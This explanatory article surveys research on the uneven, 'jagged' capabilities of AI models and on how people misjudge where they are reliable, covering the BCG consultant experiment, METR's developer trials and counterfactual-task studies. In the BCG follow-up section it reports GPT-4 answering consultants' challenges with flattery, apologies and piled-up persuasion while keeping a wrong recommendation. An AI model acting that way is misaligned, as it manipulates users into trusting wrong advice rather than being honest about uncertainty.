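# The jagged frontier of AI capability and human misjudgments of where AI is reliable

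## What "jagged" means and how trust passes from one task to another

The jagged frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the boundary between the tasks an AI system does well and the tasks it does badly. It is called jagged because it doesn't track how hard people find the tasks, so a system may do a hard task well and an easier one badly. This matters because people decide which tasks to give an AI system largely from what they have already seen it do. Success at a hard task would be good evidence of success at easier ones if the boundary were smooth, but it may be very weak evidence when the boundary is jagged.

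Two results from November 2026 show how uneven AI capability is. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), two organizations that look after Lean and its library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in the proof. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that Alpöge guided Claude over a period of months. In the same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, showed models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front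 had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. Such mistakes are uncommon in the best systems, which answered 96% to 98% of the team's elementary questions correctly on a single try. A few months earlier, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested six models on harder pictures, which a viewer has to scan or trace piece by piece. The best model solved 10.6% of the items, while three people averaged 96.1%.

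### Some basic terms

A language model is a program that continues text. The user gives it a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a document (most current models also accept pictures), and the model produces what should come next. Developers train the model on a very large body of text by having it repeatedly guess the next word and adjusting the numbers inside it so that later guesses improve.

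Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, applies the method to a toy case, the sliding puzzle in which a player moves fifteen numbered tiles into order. Bhatia writes each solved game as a sentence with sixteen symbols for the starting board, one for each tile that moves, and a period at the end. Predicting the next symbol in such a sentence means predicting the next move, and a model that does this well enough for any starting board could fairly be said to have learned the puzzle. Nothing in this procedure forces the boards that are hard for a person to be hard for the model too.

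Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions or handle legal documents. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share of them that a model gets right. Reliability is a stricter standard than accuracy. It is how consistently a model gives correct answers over repeated attempts and close variants of a task. Two models can both have 95% accuracy if one fails the same five questions in every hundred each time and the other fails any question one time in twenty. Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, which researchers measure by the share of people who fail it or the time they need.

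### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Long before language models, researchers noticed that different tasks are hard for machines and for people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy for computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible for them to match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the history behind it. By 1965, programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed.

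Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain do both superbly and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. Human reasoning looks like the height of intelligence only because it had no competition until recently. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and acting in the world.

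If Moravec's paradox held as a general law, anyone could forecast a machine's performance by reversing their own sense of difficulty. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, denies that it has this predictive power. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that the impression of a reversal comes from which tasks researchers find interesting. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines (playing tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), but almost nobody discusses them. Leaving them out produces a strong negative correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, whether or not that correlation exists across all tasks. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because the old reasoning programs worked only in closed domains such as chess, where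 the rules are complete.

The objection is a good one, and it also applies to newer evidence. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of elementary task and found a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal and 0 no relation. But they had kept only questions that at least one model had failed and that seemed easy for people, so the figure covers questions on which people and models were likely to differ. The objection does not rule out the more cautious version of the paradox in Erdil (2024), *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, which says only that a task's difficulty for humans correlates weakly at best with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not draw a box around each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

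Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks well within AI's reach and others that are beyond it, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level". The 2026 journal version defines the frontier slightly differently. A task is inside it if people do the task better with AI and outside it if they do worse, which is what the team had measured in an experiment with 758 management consultants. The two definitions can classify the same task differently, because a person may correct a bad answer from the AI or misuse a good one.

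Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media on July 25, 2024. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Within three minutes Ethan Mollick, who had worked on the 2023 paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before (O'Toole, 2026, *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*). Dell'Acqua and colleagues had described a similar idea, but they were concerned with tasks that look equally hard and turn out differently. Karpathy's example is nearer to Moravec's, in which a machine does something hard but fails at something easy. Karpathy also wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged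 intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*).

### Three claims in one word

That last remark is a separate claim, one of three that writers now use "jagged" to make. The first is that AI systems do well on some tasks and badly on others. The second is that how well a system does on a task does not track how hard people find it. The third is that people cannot predict where a system will fail. Writers often treat these as one claim, but none of them implies the others.

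A pocket calculator's abilities are very uneven, and they don't match what people find easy or hard. It can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly but can't name the color of a lemon. Yet nobody misjudges what it can do, because users quickly learn that it does arithmetic and nothing else.

If a program passed and failed exam questions in exactly the order that pupils do, its performance would be uneven but would follow human difficulty. People might still be unable to predict it, because someone who had seen it answer only first-year questions wouldn't know whether it could answer third-year ones. People can also misjudge a program whose performance is even. If a program got 80% right on every kind of task, users who expected it to behave like a person would overrate it on the easy tasks and underrate it on the hard ones.

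The claims also need different evidence. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 language model variants for as many distinct ideas as they could produce on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models produced more ideas on average, but their totals also varied more, with long lists on some questions and very short ones on others. Individual models were also strong in one branch of science and weaker in another. These results are good evidence of unevenness, but they have no bearing on the second claim, which requires a measure of how hard people find the same questions, or on the third, which requires people to commit to a forecast before they see the result.

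An absurd error that circulates online is also poor evidence for the third claim. Once everyone has heard that a model gets wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, that failure is easy to predict. The claim also refers to "people" in general, but a newcomer may be unable to foresee failures that a daily user has learned to avoid.

### Task similarity for people and for models

People carry trust from one task to another because this works with other people. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) observes that a person's skill at one task can often predict their ability at similar tasks, but that this does not hold for current AI. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) give the example of someone who, after seeing a model answer college physics questions, may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but conclude nothing about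 Japanese literature. They call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model's response to one question changes a person's belief that the model will answer another correctly.

Conditional probability makes the comparison exact. Take two tasks, A and B, and write

- H(B | A) for the chance of success on B that a person expects after seeing the model succeed on A;
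- M(B | A) for the share of cases in which the model actually succeeds on B, among those in which it succeeds on A.

The difference H(B | A) − M(B | A) is the error in the person's trust. The person trusts the model too much on B when the difference is positive and too little when it is negative.

Human task similarity is the rise from H(B), the person's expectation before seeing the model succeed at A, to H(B | A). Model task similarity is the rise from M(B) to M(B | A). Both measure a change because a high conditional probability alone does not show that two tasks are similar. A model that succeeds at B 95% of the time will usually do so after succeeding at A, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

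A model's failure on one question can say little about whether it will fail a similar one, even where a person would expect a strong link. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in families of four that differ only in surface details. In the twelve best models, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. The correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 would mean that a model always got all four questions right or all four wrong.

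An invented example shows how this gap can mislead a user. A warehouse manager has a model that is good at reading the labels in photographs of shelves, and now wants it to count the boxes in the same photographs. Before seeing the model read labels, the manager would have given it a 70% chance of counting a shelf correctly. After watching it read small, smudged print, the manager raises that to 95%, because counting boxes is easier for a person. The model actually counts correctly in 59% of all photographs and in 60% of those whose labels it reads correctly. Human task similarity is therefore 25 percentage points, and model task similarity is one.

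Suppose counting a shelf by hand costs $2, the model's count is practically free, and a wrong count leads to a wrong order costing $20. The manager has the model count the shelves in 1,000 photographs whose labels it has read correctly.

| | Manager's expectation | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct counts | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong counts | 50 | 400 |
| Cost of wrong counts | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of counting by hand instead | $2,000 | $2,000 |

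The manager expects to save $1,000 and loses $6,000. Delegation saves money only if the chance of an error times $20 is less than $2, so the model must succeed more than 90% of the time. More generally, if c is the cost of doing the task by hand and L is the loss from an error, the success rate must exceed 1 − c/L. Vafa and colleagues allow for a similar threshold in their account of how people choose, in which a person may use the model wherever their belief in its success exceeds some level. The manager loses money by believing that the success rate is above the threshold when it is below. If a wrong count cost only $3, the threshold would fall to about 33%, delegation would save money even at a 60% success rate, and the same misjudgment would not have changed the decision.

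Trust can also be too low, and that mistake is harder to notice because no wrong result turns up to reveal it. Suppose the manager, after seeing the miscounts, refuses to let the model work out reorder quantities, which it would have gotten right 99% of the time. At the same prices, working out each quantity by hand costs $2, while the model's errors would have cost an average of 20 cents per quantity.

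The same reasoning complicates comparisons between models. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user, having discovered this, gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Its user sees the advanced answers, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three types of question. If it receives equal numbers of each type, the second model gets a third of its questions wrong, while the first gets none wrong. Yet no benchmark with a fixed set of questions could rank the second model below the first, because it correctly answers everything the first can and more.

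## Field experiments with consultants and programmers

The warehouse manager was a made-up example, but professionals have made similar mistakes in controlled experiments. In 2023 researchers gave GPT-4, then the most capable model available, to management consultants and measured how their work changed. In 2025 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, timed experienced programmers with and without AI tools, and asked them before and after how much time they thought the tools saved.

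### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the experiment, which Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and business school researchers ran in May and June 2023. BCG is a consultancy that hires about 1% of its applicants. The 758 consultants who took part were early in their careers and made up about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. They had reason to try hard, because honest effort counted toward their annual bonus and the firm told supervisors which of them had finished in the top 20%.

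The researchers split the consultants into two groups and gave each a different main task. Everyone first completed a task without AI to establish a baseline for their skill. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4 through a chat tool, or GPT-4 plus an overview of prompt engineering. The overview used videos and documents to explain how to word requests to get good answers.

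In one arm, 385 consultants developed a product for an imaginary footwear company. After inventing a drink as their baseline task, they had 90 minutes for 18 tasks, from the first idea to the launch. They listed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at an underserved market, picked one, described a prototype and divided the market into customer groups. They also wrote slogans, questions for a focus group, a press release and a memo to inspire employees. The last task was to outline a long magazine article about the process.

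In the other arm, 373 consultants advised the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words naming the one brand to invest in for revenue growth and suggesting ways to improve that brand. They worked from financial data in a spreadsheet and from notes on interviews with company insiders.

The team chose the product tasks because GPT-4 had done them well in pretests with simple prompts. They designed the Kleding case so that consultants would solve it and GPT-4 would not, starting from the kind of business case BCG uses in job interviews and revising it several times. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how the figures should be read and led to a different brand. GPT-4 could be given all the material, including the interviews. According to *Back to the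 Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, it processed the surface numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

### Gains on the product tasks, losses on the Kleding case

The averages for each group, from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, are as follows. Graders scored quality and coherence from 1 to 10.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
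|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last product task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality of product answers | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Correct brand in the Kleding case | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on the Kleding case | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the Kleding note | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more product tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and wrote answers that scored about 32% higher. The gain in quality depends on who graded the answers and what they looked for. The 2023 working paper reported a gain of more than 40%, using the average of two graders per answer instead of the journal version's three. Design students with experience in footwear later regraded all 18 tasks and found gains of 36% to 39%. When such students rated each shoe idea separately, for creativity alone, the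 gain was only 12% to 14%. None of these graders knew who had used AI, and all preferred the work done with it.

Weaker consultants seemed to gain most from GPT-4. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that those in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% with it, and those in the upper half by 11%. Part of that gap may be chance, because each person was compared with their own earlier score, and people who have just done unusually badly tend to do better the next time, with or without AI.

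On the Kleding case, access to GPT-4 made consultants less likely to recommend the right brand. About 84% of consultants without AI were right, compared with 65% of the two GPT-4 groups combined, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 16% to 35%. The "19% less likely" in the journal version's abstract is a difference in percentage points, as the body of the paper makes clear. The relative drop in correct answers was 23%.

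The prompting overview had slightly improved the product answers, but on this task the GPT-4 group that received it was even less accurate than the GPT-4 group that didn't. The 11-point gap is only suggestive, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the overview made no difference.

Graders who had not been told the right brand scored the notes for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Using GPT-4 raised those scores whether or not the recommendation was correct. The paper's estimates imply that incorrect recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 on average, while correct ones written without it scored about 6. A chief executive who judged the advice by how well it was argued would therefore often have preferred the wrong advice.

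### What a single chosen task can establish

The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, so the drop in accuracy is good evidence that access caused it. The experiment shows that GPT-4 made trained professionals worse at at least one task of the kind they do at work. It can't show how common such tasks were in 2023, because it included only one, which the team had designed so that the model would get it wrong. The 18 tasks on which AI helped were chosen because GPT-4 did them well, so neither result shows whether AI makes consultants better or worse in general.

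The 2023 working paper mentions that it was difficult to design a task on which skilled people would consistently outperform the AI. This suggests that such tasks were not common, at least among self-contained cases that fit into an hour. But the team doesn't report how many cases they tried and discarded, so we can't estimate how common they were.

Differences in grading also complicate reading the two arms as equally difficult tasks on opposite sides of a frontier. BCG professionals designed the tasks to be comparably complex, but graders judged the Kleding case by whether the answer was correct and the product tasks by quality, since choosing a slogan, for example, has no correct answer. GPT-4 helped in both arms on the measure they more or less shared, which was how good the writing seemed to a grader. Some of the contrast may therefore be between writing persuasively and reaching a true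 conclusion, though a single note to a chief executive requires both. The researchers place the persuasive part of the Kleding case inside the frontier.

The experiment also doesn't test whether trust carries over from one task to another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* suggests that losses can emerge when an AI system performs exceptionally well on adjacent tasks, which is how trust would spread across a jagged frontier. But no consultant used GPT-4 on the product tasks and then faced the Kleding case, and the main results include no forecast of whether GPT-4 would get the case right. In the notation of the previous section, the experiment shows the harm from misplaced trust but doesn't measure H(B | A).

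### Overreliance as the explanation

Dell'Acqua and his coauthors attribute the errors to overreliance, meaning that consultants accepted GPT-4's output when they should have checked it. The experiment's design supports this explanation, because using the tool was optional and a consultant who ignored it should have done as well as the group without AI. Across the two groups with access, 97.6% of consultants used it at least once. These groups also spent less time on the Kleding case than the group without AI, and the group that spent the least time was the least accurate.

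The only direct evidence of copying comes from the other arm. For the 2023 working paper, the team compared each product answer with the most similar reply the consultant had received from GPT-4. They counted the character changes needed to turn one into the other and converted the count into a score from 0 (everything changed) to 1 (an exact copy). The most common average score was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by pasting in a reply and changing a few words. Consultants who copied more received higher grades, and those who had seen the overview copied more.

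Copying was therefore sensible on the product tasks, but it would have hurt performance on the Kleding case, which may explain why the overview seemed to do harm there. The working paper states that people who performed badly with AI tended to adopt its output blindly and question it less, but it gives no copying scores for the Kleding arm. A high score is also ambiguous, since a consultant might have refined a reply through many rounds of prompting before pasting it in.

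Later work sorted the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the Kleding case into three groups by how they used it. The researchers write in Fortune (2026) that they examined nearly 5,000 interactions. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, about 60% of the consultants were "cyborgs", who worked with the model at every stage, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back. Another 27% were "self-automators", who handed over nearly the whole task. The remaining 14% were "centaurs", who kept control of the analysis and asked for specific help, such as the formula for a compound annual growth rate. The centaurs recommended the right brand most often.

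That ranking fits the overreliance explanation, but the consultants chose their own styles. Someone who already understood the case would have had less reason to hand it to the AI and would have been more likely to solve it anyway. Researchers would have to assign people to work like centaurs to learn whether doing so improves accuracy.

Another follow-up found that some consultants did try to check GPT-4's answers. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that 72 consultants tried to validate the answers by questioning the model. Its first replies typically added statistics and other material supporting the original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further challenges produced a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Logs of these replies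 can't show how many people were talked out of a correct answer, but they do show why asking a model to defend its answer is a poor check. The evidence against GPT-4's recommendation was in the interview notes, where a consultant could have found it without asking the model.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full BCG design with a newer model. The closest study is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%. Gains were larger for analytical tasks than for tasks that required the model to use other tools over several steps. These results are evidence that newer models help professionals more on average, though still unevenly. They don't show whether a newer model would solve the Kleding case,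 or whether consultants would notice the model's error on a new case that it got wrong. The 2023 accuracy figures are for GPT-4 as of April 2023.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Unlike the BCG experiment, METR's trial recorded what people expected from AI before they used it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

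Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and prohibited on 110, and tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any changes a project reviewer asked for, so developers could not appear faster by submitting careless work.

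The researchers measured the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so that a negative S is a saving. Developers forecast an S of −24%. The estimate from the recorded times was +19%, which means that tasks took longer when AI was allowed. After the study, the same developers estimated that AI had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues had also described the study to outside experts and asked for predictions, and these were further off than the developers' own. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures come to:

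| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long jobs from short ones. But they were wrong about how AI would change those times, and doing the work barely changed their minds. One reason may be that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also reported that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed.

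Recordings of the developers' screens show where the time went. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing that output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

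- developers were too optimistic about AI;
- they already knew their projects very well;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI's output was unreliable;
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

Optimism belongs on that list because the developers were free not to use the tools. If they had known which tasks AI would speed up, and used it only on those, being allowed to use it could hardly have slowed them down. They may also have had other reasons for using it. Some said the experiment had led them to use AI more than usual, but the slowdown was similar among those who reported normal use. Some may have preferred easier work to faster work, but that wouldn't explain why they believed they had been faster.

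The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The misjudgment is more certain, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers remembered.

The result also covers a narrow kind of work. Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to small new projects or to code the programmer doesn't know, where they think AI may well save time. They cite an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a short, self-contained exercise that resembles much of what models see in training. That speedup would have been a poor guide to whether AI speeds up maintaining a million lines of code, even though both tasks are programming.

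The trial also shows the difference between the two definitions of the frontier given in the previous section. In preliminary tests on several of these projects, an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps by itself) could often write the core of the requested change, though it typically left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Yet people completed such tasks more slowly when they could use AI. A demonstration that the agent could write the core of a change would therefore have been weak evidence about whether AI helped people finish the whole task faster.

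### METR's follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported that the slowdown had probably ended (METR 2026). The new trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time when allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

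Developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join METR's study because it would forbid AI on half their tasks, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. If such estimates were right, the trial was missing the tasks on which AI saved the most time. Working time had also become harder to record, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

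*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on an online forum, estimates speedups of between 5% and 25% depending on the context. One of its estimates, about 20%, uses values deliberately chosen to lean toward high speedups, to see how much the missing developers and tasks might matter.

Developers withheld tasks because they expected AI to save a great deal of time on them, but the first trial had shown that such expectations can be badly wrong. They may have been right by late 2025, when the tools were better, but the experiment can't test this on tasks that nobody submitted. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which every developer receives a fixed task to do with or without AI. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing which work to include, but the trials would lose the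 first trial's main strength, which was that developers were doing their own real work.

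## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

The product tasks and the Kleding case differed in so many ways that the BCG experiment couldn't show which difference made GPT-4 fail. Researchers can narrow down the cause by taking a task that a model does well and changing one rule or convention, such as using base 9 instead of base 10 for addition. The changed version is called a counterfactual task. A model should do about as well on it if it has learned the general procedure, and worse if it has learned habits specific to the usual version.

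In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 sets of familiar tasks with one rule changed and gave them to four models from early 2023, including GPT-4. They tried to choose changes that kept the reasoning procedure the same and made the task no harder, so that any drop in accuracy would come from the task being less familiar.

### Addition in base 9

Everyday arithmetic uses base 10, in which each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In 27 + 62, the right-hand digits add up to 9, which fits in one digit, so there is nothing to carry. The left-hand digits add up to 8, so the answer is 89.

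Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we start with seven plus two, which is still nine. No single digit stands for nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same as in base 10, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

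When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To test whether models had misread or ignored the instruction about the base, Wu's team also gave each one a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one (after 18 comes 20). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding the instruction can't explain most of its wrong sums.

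GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a base is in text more closely than how much it differs from ordinary base-10 arithmetic. It scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, but only 56.5% in base 11, which is closer to base 10 but less common. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 sums have more digits on average, which could cause extra mistakes. By that reasoning, though, GPT-4 should have done even worse in base 8.

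### Programs, chess and maps

For a programming task, the team invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1, as some real languages do, instead of from 0. Item 4 in the string "qrstu" is therefore u in Python and t in ThonPy. GPT-4 had to work out what short programs would produce under each rule.

In the chess task, GPT-4 had to judge whether the first four moves of a game were legal, either from the normal starting position or with the knights and bishops swapped. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. Another task was to work out objects' coordinates from compass directions, and the changed version rotated the directions 180 degrees. Another was to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the changed version used premises that contradict common sense.

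GPT-4's accuracy when prompted to reason step by step was as follows.

| Task and change | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running programs, counting from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Legal chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Compass directions, rotated 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
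| Logic, premises contrary to common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 could always report where the knights and bishops started, but it was barely better than chance at judging which moves that position allowed. Performance fell least on the logic task, possibly because a model can replace the odd words in the premises with sensible ones and solve the ordinary problem.

GPT-4 still beat chance on most changed tasks, so these results don't mean that it had only memorized answers. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also generally did better on the changed one. GPT-4 learned from examples too, and its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% with 16 worked sums in the prompt, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can coexist in one model.

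GPT-4's success in base 10 was therefore some evidence that it would succeed in base 9, but much weaker evidence than it would be for a person who had also shown that they understood the new base. The experiment doesn't show whether people would overestimate GPT-4 here, because the team didn't ask anyone to predict its scores.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A model's accuracy can also vary widely when the rule stays the same and only the answer changes. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

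The same pattern appeared in other tasks with only one right answer. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% when it wasn't. In one example it counted 30 letters correctly, then also answered 30, which is more common in text than 29, for a string of 29 letters.

McCoy and his coauthors had predicted these effects from how developers train language models. Training to predict the next word rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people are likely to write. The researchers argue that the model still favors such text in tasks where probability should not matter.

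Bayes' rule shows how this could produce wrong answers. Let x be the coded message and y a possible decoding. Then

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y),

where P(x | y) measures how well the coded letters fit the sentence and P(y) is how common the sentence is in text. For a perfect decoder, P(x | y) is zero for every sentence but the right one, so P(y) has no effect. If the decoder is imperfect, wrong sentences keep some probability and the common ones have an advantage. Suppose the letters favor the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common. The combined odds then favor the wrong sentence by 5 to 1.

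These errors are hard for a user to notice because they read well. In one of McCoy's examples, GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifted the letters 13 places. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Those two ciphers also show a separate effect, that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. Similarly, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

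A year later the team repeated part of the study on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100% accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9%.

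The gap reappeared on harder tasks. Given lists of words that all began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Training for reasoning had greatly expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but its accuracy still depended partly on how likely the answer was, ranging on the shift cipher from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also typically generated more intermediate text for unlikely answers, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it got them right.

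### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Altering the numbers in a word problem is an even smaller change, since it leaves every rule in place. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used this to test whether models solve school mathematics by reasoning or by matching problems to ones seen in training. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems that may have leaked into models' training data. They replaced the names and numbers with blanks, then filled in each resulting template 50 times.

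The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models. They also made some questions longer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call whose rate drops after 10 minutes, and the longer version adds a second drop and a discount on large bills. In a final test, they added a detail that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

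These are the results for four of the models, the first of which is a small model from Google.

| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had little effect on most models, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and his coauthors hypothesized that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. They pointed out that most models did worse on the new questions than on the originals, and that scores varied a good deal among the 50 sets.

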